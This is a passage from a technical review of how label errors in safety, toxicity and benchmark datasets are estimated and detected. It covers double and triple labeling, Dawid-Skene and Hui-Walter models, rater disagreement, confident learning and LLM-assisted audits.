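Snippets wrongly labeled injurious could make the classifiers look worse than they were. The four classifiers together missed four different snippets, which the researchers reread. They considered only one clearly injurious, a line that mentions a character who has died. In another, someone remarks that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The classifier trained on every kind of adversarial example missed this line and one about remembering a past life, which counts as an injury only because it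 implies that somebody once died. Under a narrower definition of injury, this classifier might have missed none of the labeled injuries.

The true number of misses could be zero or well over ten. This uncertainty also limits what the test can show about adversarial training, which did not measurably improve the classifiers on ordinary stories. When one classifier has two misses and another has three, a single doubtful label can decide which looks better.

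### What single labels imply for the training data

Most of the training snippets had only one label, so their errors couldn't be found by comparing raters. The initial training set held 166,210 snippets, about 10% of them labeled injurious. The snippets with one label would include roughly 1,400 injuries marked harmless if single raters missed 8.8% of injuries, but only about 30 if they missed 0.2%.

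A double-labeled subset can help estimate the errors in the rest of a dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) uses this approach on posts that fact-checkers had sorted by credibility. Junior fact-checkers labeled many posts alone, while others also went through a second coding and a senior review. The researchers counted how often the junior label changed in the second group, separately for each language, and used the results to correct the estimates for posts with only a junior label. The correction works only if the posts with two labels resemble the others. Redwood's test set would be a doubtful guide to label errors in its training set, where injuries were four times as common and raters could answer "Unsure".

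### A third label, or an audit of agreed items

According to the lead researcher, Redwood could have afforded more labels, but they were expensive. A third blind label on every test snippet would have required another 100,000 verdicts, but it would have allowed separate estimates of misses and false flags. Two labels sort the snippets into three groups, with two, one or no votes for injury. Because the groups must add up to the total, they give only two independent numbers, too few to estimate the prevalence, the miss rate and the false-flag rate. A third label adds the missing number, as long as the raters err independently, and statistical models of three or more raters build on this.

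A third rater also reveals disagreement that a pair can miss. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people independently judged the safety of each of 84 actions. They were unanimous on 70 and split two to one on the other 14. If only two of the three had judged each action, they would have agreed on about five of those 14, and the disagreement on those five would have gone unnoticed. The dissenter may have been the one who was wrong.

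But a third rater with the same misunderstanding would confirm the first two. To find that kind of error, someone who knows the guideline better has to relabel items the raters agreed on, without seeing their labels. Relabeling a random sample of these items would give only a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If 19 injuries were hidden among Redwood's 97,586 "harmless" snippets, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 82% of the time. An auditor who found none in the sample could not rule out nearly 300 among all the snippets.

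Teams building recent safety datasets use less labor to look for errors among items that annotators agreed on. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators choose how a system should handle a request or answer: allow it, add a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. The pairs agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 labels. A model also assessed the items, and an item went to review if the annotators disagreed with each other or with the model. For each disputed item, a lead adjudicator and another model each proposed a label, and three annotators who had not worked on the item voted without knowing which proposal came from the model. The pairs disagreed far more often than Redwood's did, but they had four options instead of two, and around 40% of the items called for something other than "allow".

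Redwood could have made a similar check by rereading the snippets that both raters called harmless but the classifier scored as most likely to contain an injury. This would probably have found more errors per hour than rereading snippets at random, but not the injuries that the classifier also missed.

Raters can also flag cases they are unsure about, which helps identify labels that need review even though the raters agree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts labeled the agents' outputs without seeing each other's verdicts, the reference labels or the model's name. They could mark a case as ambiguous and send it to a third expert, which can catch cases where both were unsure but guessed the same label.

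Asking a second, different question about an item may expose a problem that the first one missed. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, went through several stages of checking. Of 1,500 cases, 57 passed the first stage as valid but failed the second because they did not seem to fit their intended risk. A senior researcher reviewed all 57, removed 21 and kept the other 36 with a note that they could belong to more than one category.

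## Separating rater error from real disagreement in toxicity ratings

Toxicity datasets often have more than two ratings per text. In one released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online discussion, four to ten people judged whether each of 1.8 million comments was toxic, according to *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Raters often disagree. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study of 20,000 tweets in which agreement was only 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Some of those raters may have been careless, while others may have read carefully and reached a different view. Statistical models can estimate each rater's error rate without reference labels, but the standard ones assume that every comment has a single right label.

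### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the best-known of these models in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In the model, each text has a true label that nobody observes, and each rater has their own matrix of error rates, which for a yes-or-no question means a miss rate and a false-flag rate. Because the error rates are also unknown, the algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to work out which labels are probably true, and repeats the two steps.

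Suppose that 5% of comments are harmful, and that three raters each catch 80% of harmful comments (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 95% of harmless ones (their specificity). Two of them call a comment harmful and one calls it safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is harmful is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.00640}{0.00640 + 0.00226} \approx 74\%$$

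At 1% prevalence, the same three votes would give only a 35% chance that the comment is harmful, so the majority label would probably be wrong. The chance also depends on which rater dissented. At 5% prevalence, it would fall from 74% to 22% if the rater who voted "safe" missed only 2% of harmful comments instead of 20%.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Give each comment $i$ a starting probability $q_i$ of being harmful, such as the share of its raters who called it harmful.
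2. Estimate the prevalence as the average of these probabilities, and each rater's error rates as weighted counts. With $x_{ij} = 1$ if rater $j$ called comment $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise,
$$m_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i (1 - x_{ij})}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1 - q_i)\, x_{ij}}{\sum_i (1 - q_i)}$$
where the sums cover the comments that rater $j$ labeled.
3. Recalculate every $q_i$ from the new rates with Bayes' rule, as in the example.
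4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, the comment from the example counts as 0.74 of a miss for the rater who called it safe, and as 0.26 of a false flag for each of the other two. A bad starting guess can lead the procedure to a poor solution, so analysts usually try several.

### When votes alone are enough

The algorithm produces error rates from any set of votes, even when the votes can't determine them. Redwood's pairs of labels had this problem because very different mixtures of misses and false flags could explain the same number of disagreements. A first check is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities in the data. Two raters produce four patterns of votes, but only three of the patterns' shares are independent because all four add up to 1. If each rater has their own miss rate and false-flag rate, there are five unknowns,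 including the prevalence, which is more than three quantities can determine.

| Design | Observable quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 (one prevalence, four error rates) |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 (one prevalence, six error rates) |
| Two raters, two populations of different prevalence | 6 | 6 (two prevalences, four error rates) |

Hui and Walter worked out the two-population design for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). A second population adds three observable quantities and only one unknown, its prevalence, as long as each test has the same error rates in both populations. The two prevalences must differ, or the second population adds no new information. The Wikipedia comments look well suited to this design because attacks were far more common in blocked users' comments than in the random sample.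 But if blocked users' attacks are more blatant, raters will miss fewer of them, which violates the assumption of equal error rates.

Even with enough observable quantities to estimate the unknowns, the analyst has to assume that the raters do better than chance, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" throughout gives a second solution that fits equally well. When there are exactly as many unknowns as observable quantities, a good fit is no evidence that the assumptions are right. Four raters give 15 quantities for nine unknowns, which leaves six to test the model with.

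All three counts also assume conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's vote gives no information about another's. Shared misunderstandings and differences in difficulty between comments both break this assumption. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 comments are harmful. Half of these are blunt insults, which every rater catches, and half are veiled threats, which each rater independently catches half the time. Nobody flags a harmless comment. The true miss rate is 25%, but with three raters the model would estimate it at 10%. It would also estimate the prevalence at 3.9% instead of 5% and the false-flag rate at 0.3% instead of zero, because when only one rater catches a veiled threat, the model often treats that correct flag as a false alarm. These estimates would reproduce the vote counts exactly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the counts.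 More elaborate models allow for difficulty, but they have more unknowns and need more raters or further assumptions.

### The case for the minority vote

In that example, the model discounted lone voters who were right. Many researchers object more broadly that someone who votes against the majority may have understood the comment but disagree about whether it is toxic. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that dataset builders should keep such variation because it is informative.

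There is good evidence that much of the disagreement isn't random. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants. Lapses in attention would not produce that pattern. Raters can also agree very well when the text is clear. *HateCheck* (2020) collected five labels for each of 3,901 deliberately clear-cut test cases and reported a kappa of 0.93. It used trained annotators, but the result still suggests that much of the disagreement over ordinary comments comes from the comments themselves.

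The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one correct answer. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five votes each. On some items the two groups held opposite views, and individual raters sometimes answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related models remained accurate about the majority's view but got the minority's view wrong more often.

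Ivey and colleagues propose a model that estimates a separate true label for each group. In simulated data, it recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's reliability also correlated more strongly with the true values (0.81) than those of MACE, an extension of Dawid-Skene (0.58). However, the simulated data matched the model's assumption that everyone in a group agrees unless they answer at random. The analyst also has to know which group each rater belongs to. And when the groups rarely disagreed, the model overestimated how often they did, so it treated some noise as real disagreement.

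### Raters who contradict themselves

Gordon and colleagues separate noise from opinion without sorting people into groups. If someone calls a comment toxic one day and harmless the next, at least one of those labels isn't their settled view. They call the label a person would give most often the person's primary label. If each label has a chance $p$ of differing from it, two labels by the same person will disagree at the rate

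$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

This is the formula for two independent raters again, applied to one person on two occasions.

Jigsaw's dataset contains 100,696 repeat ratings, in which a rater judged the same comment again. Few comments had more than two repeats, so the researchers pooled comments whose votes had split in similar ways. Where 55% to 60% of raters had voted "toxic", people contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, which gives a $p$ of about 18%. The average over the dataset was 12.2%. The researchers then removed this noise from each comment's votes. Random flips push votes toward an even split, so removing them turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35.

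They used the corrected votes to calculate the best score any toxicity classifier could achieve. Their hypothetical classifier always gives the majority's label, so it is perfect by the usual standard, but it does much worse when each person's own label counts as the truth for that person. The table shows precision, recall and ROC AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen toxic case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one).

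| Labels that count as the truth | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every recorded label, noise included | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Primary labels, estimated from repeat ratings | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Primary labels, estimated from patterns across raters | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.623 |

Using repeat ratings to remove noise closes only about an eighth of the gap between 0.697 and a perfect score. The recall of 0.494 means that about half of the "toxic" verdicts people would stand by are on comments that most raters considered harmless. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate the noise from patterns across raters, and removing it closes more than a third of the gap. The split between noise and opinion therefore depends a good deal on the method, but stable disagreement is the larger part with both methods.

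Performance on this task falls from 0.973 to 0.726 when both figures are for the same classifier, which the team trained. The paper's abstract instead reports a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, which compares the best published score of a real classifier with the highest possible score for the imaginary one.

To validate the method, the team used 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and identified that person's most frequent answer. Raters gave a different answer 10.1% of the time, close to the method's estimate of 11.2%. But the correction moved the imaginary classifier's measured accuracy only 27% of the way toward the value computed from the most frequent answers, so the noise estimate is more trustworthy than the corrected scores.

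Self-consistency also misses some label errors. A rater who misreads the question the same way every time is perfectly consistent, like the DICES raters who marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had written. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it. But a rater who changes their answer may not have made a mistake, since they may find both answers acceptable and notice different parts of the text each time.

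Few projects collect the data for such a check. *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found that language researchers rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. In a small exercise with toxic posts for *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of the research team were consistent 86% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the form they used.

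### Labels that people take back

A repeat rating can show that someone changed their answer, but not which answer they would defend. In VariErr, where annotators reviewed their own reasons, nobody still defended 15% of the labels. The annotators also judged one another's reasons, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a reason as accepted if at least two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. By that standard, 236 of the 878 labels (27%) had no accepted reason.

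The measured error rate nearly doubles when peers, rather than the annotators themselves, judge the labels. Agreement on the labels, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first, 0.50 without the labels that annotators had taken back, and 0.69 with only the labels that peers accepted. Removing whatever other people reject will usually raise agreement, so the last figure doesn't show that the peers were right.

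VariErr also provides a direct estimate of how often an unpopular label is a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the top 100, 42 were errors by the annotators' own later judgment. These labels were almost three times as likely as the average label to be wrong, but at least one annotator still stood by most of them. This share could easily differ for toxicity, since VariErr concerns the logical relation between two sentences.

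### A hundred raters against the experts

If disagreement were mostly noise, averaging over enough raters would remove it. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) come close to testing this in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 raters from a range of ages and ethnic groups, then removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 verdicts per conversation, so the share of "unsafe" verdicts has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

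The crowd's majority verdict differed from the in-house safety experts' label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Random slips can't explain such a lopsided result. The crowd called fewer conversations unsafe even though a rater's verdict counted as unsafe if they answered "yes" to just one of the detailed safety questions. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule, under which a conversation that 45% of raters find unsafe counts as safe.

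The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels are a sensible reference for anyone who defines error by the guidelines. By that standard, if the experts considered about half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's majority vote missed roughly 60% of those. Someone who wants to know what the public finds unsafe would see the same figures as evidence that the experts are stricter than most people. A Dawid-Skene model would probably produce labels closer to the crowd's, because it estimates the true label from agreement among the votes. Aroyo and colleagues say that distinguishing sincere disagreement from rater error will take more work.

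### Checking labels with a language model

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, use language models to look for labels that nobody could reasonably defend. They call a label reasonable if a person who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. Their method, label-in-a-haystack prompting, shows a model a series of labeled examples, including the text in question with its recorded label, and then asks it to label that text. The model could copy the recorded label, so when a capable model gives a different label, the recorded one must be very far from what the model would predict. The method flags the recorded label and offers the model's answer as a replacement.

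Most of the tests used emotion labels. Six of the researchers' colleagues judged whether labels from the SemEval emotion dataset were reasonable, and the results depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Copied labels judged reasonable | Flagged labels judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama-3 70B | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

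The differences for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B could be due to chance. The two better models clearly found many bad labels, and the judges preferred GPT-4o mini's replacement to the original in 31 of 39 cases. But the judges also rejected 18 of the 60 labels that GPT-4o mini had copied, so the share of labels it flags would be a poor estimate of the share that are wrong.

Correcting the labels has a doubtful benefit for training. Chochlakis and colleagues trained a small classifier on SemEval and measured its F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 when they corrected both the training and the test labels, but fell to 0.680 when they corrected only the training labels and tested on the original ones. The corrected test labels may be more accurate, or the classifier may just have learned the language model's labeling tendencies and scored higher because the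 corrected test labels share them.

Only one of the datasets concerned harm. It consists of sentences containing slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed, with one set of harm labels that assumes the author belongs to the group and another that assumes the author doesn't. The models could learn either set from examples, but they did noticeably worse with the labels for authors inside the group, and the paper urges "immense" caution in sensitive settings. A tool with this bias might mark minority raters' considered judgments as errors when it should preserve them.

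### Estimates that hold under both definitions

Those who define error by a guideline count a label as wrong if the guideline rules it out, even when the label is the rater's considered view. Those who want to preserve disagreement count a label as wrong only if the rater would not stand by it or, in Chochlakis and colleagues' version, only if no reasonable person could defend it.

If a rater gives the same comment both possible labels, one label differs from their usual answer, and one differs from the guideline if the guideline settles the case. Self-contradiction is therefore evidence of error under either definition, and the share of labels that are wrong is at least half the rate of self-contradiction. For the Jigsaw comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, at least about 15% of individual labels are wrong, assuming that the repeat ratings were typical. Contradictions between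 two different people give a similar minimum only if the comment has a single right answer.

Both sides should also count the 15% of VariErr labels that annotators took back as errors, except any that were right the first time. The 27% that failed peer review are errors only if the peers' judgment outweighs the annotator's. DICES removed 19 raters, about 15% of its original pool. Both sides can accept most of those removals, because rushing through the work isn't a difference of opinion. The 34% gap between the crowd and the experts is an error rate only for those who accept the experts' guideline. The same is true of a Dawid-Skene miss rate, which also requires the raters' mistakes to be independent.

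## Confident learning and errors in ten benchmark test sets

The Dawid-Skene model needs several labels for each text, but many datasets contain only one. An auditor can still look for errors by training a classifier on the labels and checking where its predictions contradict them. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method of the same name that uses these contradictions to estimate the error rate and produce a list of flagged labels. Flagged labels are those an algorithm marks as probably wrong before anyone has checked them.

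### The algorithm

Suppose that a dataset has 900 texts labeled safe and 100 labeled harmful. The method has five steps:

1. Split the texts into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them, then use it to predict the probability that each text in the fourth part has the label "harmful". Repeat this for each part. Every text now has a prediction from a classifier that did not see its label in training and so could not have memorized it.
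2. Set a threshold for each class $j$. This is the average probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ among the $n_j$ texts that carry that label:
$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i \,:\, \text{label}_i = j} \hat{p}_i(j)$$
3. Count a text as confidently harmful if its predicted probability of "harmful" reaches the threshold for that class, whatever its recorded label. Do the same for "safe". A text that reaches both thresholds counts toward the more probable class, and a text that reaches neither is left out.
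4. Rescale the counts so that they add up to the number of texts with each recorded label.
5. Rank the texts by how much more probable the other label is than the recorded one, and flag those at the top.

Say that the thresholds come out at 70% for "harmful" and 95% for "safe". Classifiers are often less confident about a rare class, so a cut-off of 95% for both would leave out many harmful texts. The counts in step 3 might look like this:

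| | Confidently safe | Confidently harmful | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled safe | 850 | 20 | 30 | 900 |
| Labeled harmful | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |

In the first row, 20 of the 870 counted texts seem to be harmful. Rescaled to 900 texts, that makes 20 × 900/870, or 20.7 misses. In the second row, 10 of the 70 counted texts seem to be safe, which makes 14.3 false flags out of 100. The rescaled table is:

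| | Estimated safe | Estimated harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled safe | 879.3 | 20.7 | 900 |
| Labeled harmful | 14.3 | 85.7 | 100 |

The estimated overall error rate is (20.7 + 14.3)/1,000, or 3.5%. The estimated miss rate is much higher, at 20.7/(20.7 + 85.7), or 19%, and the false-flag rate is 1.6%.

Rescaling assumes that the 60 texts left out contain errors at the same rate as the other texts with the same label. Their error rate may well be higher, because the classifier was unsure about them. Even if all the confident counts are right, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and the miss rate from 18% to 45%.

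The ranking can also favor one kind of error. A text labeled harmful that the classifier gives a 96% probability of being safe would rank above a text labeled safe that it gives a 75% probability of being harmful. If the classifier is generally less confident about harm, the top of the list will contain mostly texts that may have been wrongly labeled harmful. One variant of the method avoids this by flagging the estimated number of errors of each kind, here 21 "safe" labels and 14 "harmful" ones.

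Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and no correct ones. The most important conditions are that the noise depends only on a text's true class, so every harmful text has the same chance of a wrong label, and that each predicted probability falls on the correct side of its threshold. The probabilities can otherwise be quite inaccurate.

### Ten test sets in 2021

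The best-known use of confident learning is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) set out to measure how many errors there were in the labels that researchers use to compare models. They studied ten popular datasets: six of images, three of text and one of sound. None of the ten has harmfulness labels. In two of the text datasets the labels come from reviewers' own ratings, so an "error" there is a review whose text doesn't seem to match its rating.

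The algorithm estimated how many labels were wrong, and the team flagged that many. Crowd workers then checked all the flagged labels, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. Five workers looked at each item and saw the recorded label and the one the classifier predicted, in random order. They could choose either, both or neither. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five thought the recorded label fit.

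| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Error rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (images, 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
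| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. The workers confirmed an average of 51% of flags, ranging from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet. Counting every flag as an error would have put MNIST's error rate at 1%, nearly seven times the confirmed rate.

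The confirmed errors also include items on which the workers could not agree. Of the 725 confirmed errors in the IMDB reviews, only 173 had a majority for the opposite label. The other 552 had no majority for either label, so many of them may be mixed reviews rather than clear mistakes. Counting only the 173 would lower the error rate from 2.9% to 0.7%.

### The errors among unflagged labels

All of these error rates are lower bounds, apart from mistakes by the workers and sampling error in the two largest datasets. If $\phi$ is the share of labels that the algorithm flags, the overall error rate is

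$$e = \phi\, e_F + (1-\phi)\, e_U$$

where $e_F$ is the error rate among flagged labels and $e_U$ the error rate among unflagged ones. Checking only the flags gives an estimate of $e_F$ but no information about $e_U$. The figures in the table count only the first term, as if every unflagged label were correct. Even a low $e_U$ can add a lot to the total, because most labels are unflagged.

Northcutt and colleagues measured the missing term for ImageNet by having experts review one randomly chosen unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. At least two experts reviewed each image, spending an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. The experts agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest in a joint discussion.

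The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's labels were unflagged, that adds about 14 percentage points to the original estimate of 6%, for a total of about 20%. The sample of unflagged images was large enough to narrow this addition to roughly 12 to 16 points. Flagged labels were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as the others, but most of the errors were among the unflagged labels.

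Many of these errors were in images that showed two things, where the recorded label was true but incomplete. Clear mistakes with an obvious replacement made up 17.7% of the flagged labels but only 3.2% of the unflagged ones, so the algorithm looks considerably better at finding clear mistakes. But there are eight times as many unflagged labels as flagged ones, so about half or more of the clear mistakes in the whole dataset would still be unflagged.

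The expert review also shows a weakness in the crowd workers' check. On the same flagged images, the workers chose the classifier's suggestion more often than the experts did, and "neither" less often. For one image of a camel spider, the recorded label was "tick" and the workers accepted the classifier's suggestion of "scorpion". Offering a plausible alternative makes the work quicker but may lead people to confirm the classifier's mistakes, a risk that blind relabeling avoids.

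An auditor could complete the estimate for the 1,000 texts in the same way. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 of the 35 flags, so the error rate is at least 2%. They also relabel 200 of the 965 unflagged texts, chosen at random, and find four errors. This suggests about 19 errors among the 965 and raises the estimate to 3.9%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 7%. The auditor should mix the flagged and unflagged texts before review, because reviewers might look harder for errors in texts they knew had been flagged.

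### When confident learning fails

The classifier learns from the same labels it is supposed to check, so it can learn their errors. In the earlier example of 20,000 comments, raters caught all 500 blunt insults but only half of the 500 veiled threats, and never flagged a harmless comment. If each comment has one label and a classifier learns perfectly how often raters flag each kind of comment, it would give insults a 100% probability of a "harmful" label, veiled threats 50% and harmless comments 0%. The thresholds would be about 83% for "harmful" and 99% for "safe".

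The veiled threats reach neither threshold, so the method leaves all of them out. Among the remaining comments, the labels and the predictions agree completely. Confident learning would therefore estimate a miss rate of zero, while the true rate is 25%. The Dawid-Skene model, with three raters per comment, came closer with an estimate of 10%.

The method fails here because the chance of a miss depends on the kind of text. If raters had missed every kind of harmful comment 25% of the time, the classifier would give every harmful comment a 75% probability of being labeled "harmful". The threshold would also be 75%, and the method would find all 250 misses. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method under similarly favorable conditions, by randomly changing CIFAR-10 labels at rates that depended only on the class. Their good results don't show that the method can find mistakes concentrated in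 a few difficult kinds of item.

Consistent labeling mistakes are worse than occasional ones because a classifier can learn them. If the raters had missed every veiled threat, the classifier would have learned that such comments are safe, and the method would have counted them as confidently safe. The ImageNet study found some evidence that models learn errors this way. On 1,428 images with a confirmed wrong label and a clear replacement, NASNet, the large model that agreed with the wrong labels most often, did so 20% of the time. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, did so only 7% of the time. It also gave the corrected label for 82% of the images, compared with NASNet's 66%. This comparison may be unfair to NASNet, because the team had found the images with the help of another model from the ResNet family. But it suggests that a more powerful classifier isn't necessarily better at finding label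 errors. On the ImageNet test set as a whole, removing the errors hardly changed how the models ranked.

Very small categories cause further trouble. If a category has only five labeled texts, the classifier will train on three or four of them at a time, and one wrong label can noticeably shift the threshold. The estimated error rate will also be crude, since one mistake is 20% of the labels. If raters have missed every example of a category, the method can't estimate anything for it. Many safety datasets have no separate categories for rare harms and only distinguish safe from harmful, so the common kinds of harm mostly determine the threshold.

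The method also flags correct labels when the items are unusual. In the ten-dataset study, for example, it flagged a view of a runway from inside a cockpit that was correctly labeled as an airplane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognized, and it advises caution in using the flags in place of human judgments.

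### Comparisons of detection methods

Confident learning is one of many ways to flag labels that may be wrong. Other methods use how quickly a model learns an item during training, or compare an item's label with those of the most similar items. Developers usually tested their methods on their own datasets, which made it hard to tell which worked best. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, therefore rebuilt 18 methods and tested them on nine English-language datasets. They distinguish methods that classify each label as right or wrong from methods that score how suspicious it is. Scores are more flexible because reviewers can start with the most suspicious labels and stop when their budget runs out, but someone has to choose a cut-off to get an error count.

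*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) extended such tests to instruction-tuning data, which pairs instructions with the answers a language model should learn to give. An error in this data might be a wrong answer, missing information or a reversed "yes" and "no". It compared four scores based on the probabilities a model gave to each answer during training. The simplest score, the average probability of the words in the answer, performed best.

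For one dataset, the team cleaned part of the data and then added errors on purpose, for instance by cutting off instructions or swapping answers. For the other two, they collected real errors that volunteers or reviewers had corrected, and experts confirmed them. The table shows average precision, which is roughly the share of errors among the top-ranked items, averaged over different cut-off points.

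| Dataset | Type of errors | Random ranking | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts | Artificial | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Real | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | Real | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The gain over a random ranking was 34 points for artificial errors but only 10 to 13 points for real ones. Tests with artificial errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in an audit. Even the results on real errors somewhat overstate performance, because they are the best of 16 combinations of score and model size. With the smallest model, the winning score did worse than a random ranking on Super-Natural Instructions. Errors also made up at least a third of the items in these tests, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in a dataset where errors are rarer. The team left out errors related to toxicity and safety, which they thought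 needed specialized treatment.

Language models can also flag labels without training on the dataset, so they can't learn its errors that way. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with a source. They gave the items to four language models, each with four prompts, and averaged the predicted probabilities. When the models' combined answer differed from the recorded label, two experts relabeled the item without seeing the answer or the label.

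The models' predictions differed from 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the experts found that 6.2% to 21.2% of all the labels were wrong. So between about 28% and 62% of the differences were label errors, and in the others the models were wrong. Label errors made up a larger share, more than two thirds, when the models' confidence in the other label was above 95%.

These error rates are lower bounds too, because the experts did not look at labels that the models agreed with. Nahum and colleagues also report lower limits for the full datasets, from 3.0% to 15.8%, but those account only for the small sample sizes, not for mistakes that the models share with the original raters. Such shared mistakes seem quite possible for harmfulness labels, since language models learn from human writing and sometimes from older safety datasets.

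More recent work uses language models to decide which items people should check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. It reports errors in about 42% of the items examined in each, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Its review procedure directs people to the items most likely to contain errors, which reduces the work needed to correct a dataset.

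Detection may also work less well for harmfulness than for logic, where people can usually tell whether a formula is right. Xu, Liu and Khatri (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, note that language models come close to human accuracy on objective labeling tasks but are less consistent on subjective ones. They recommend a small test with human raters to find out how much of a model's apparent error comes from ambiguity in the task.

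### Errors in AI benchmarks in 2026

Auditors can also check the problems that a strong model repeatedly fails, because the answer key for those problems may be wrong. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability with 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix a fault in a program, and its solution counts as correct only if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. These tests therefore serve as the labels.

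The audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they found. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these problems were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific details a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the problem didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for features the problem didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

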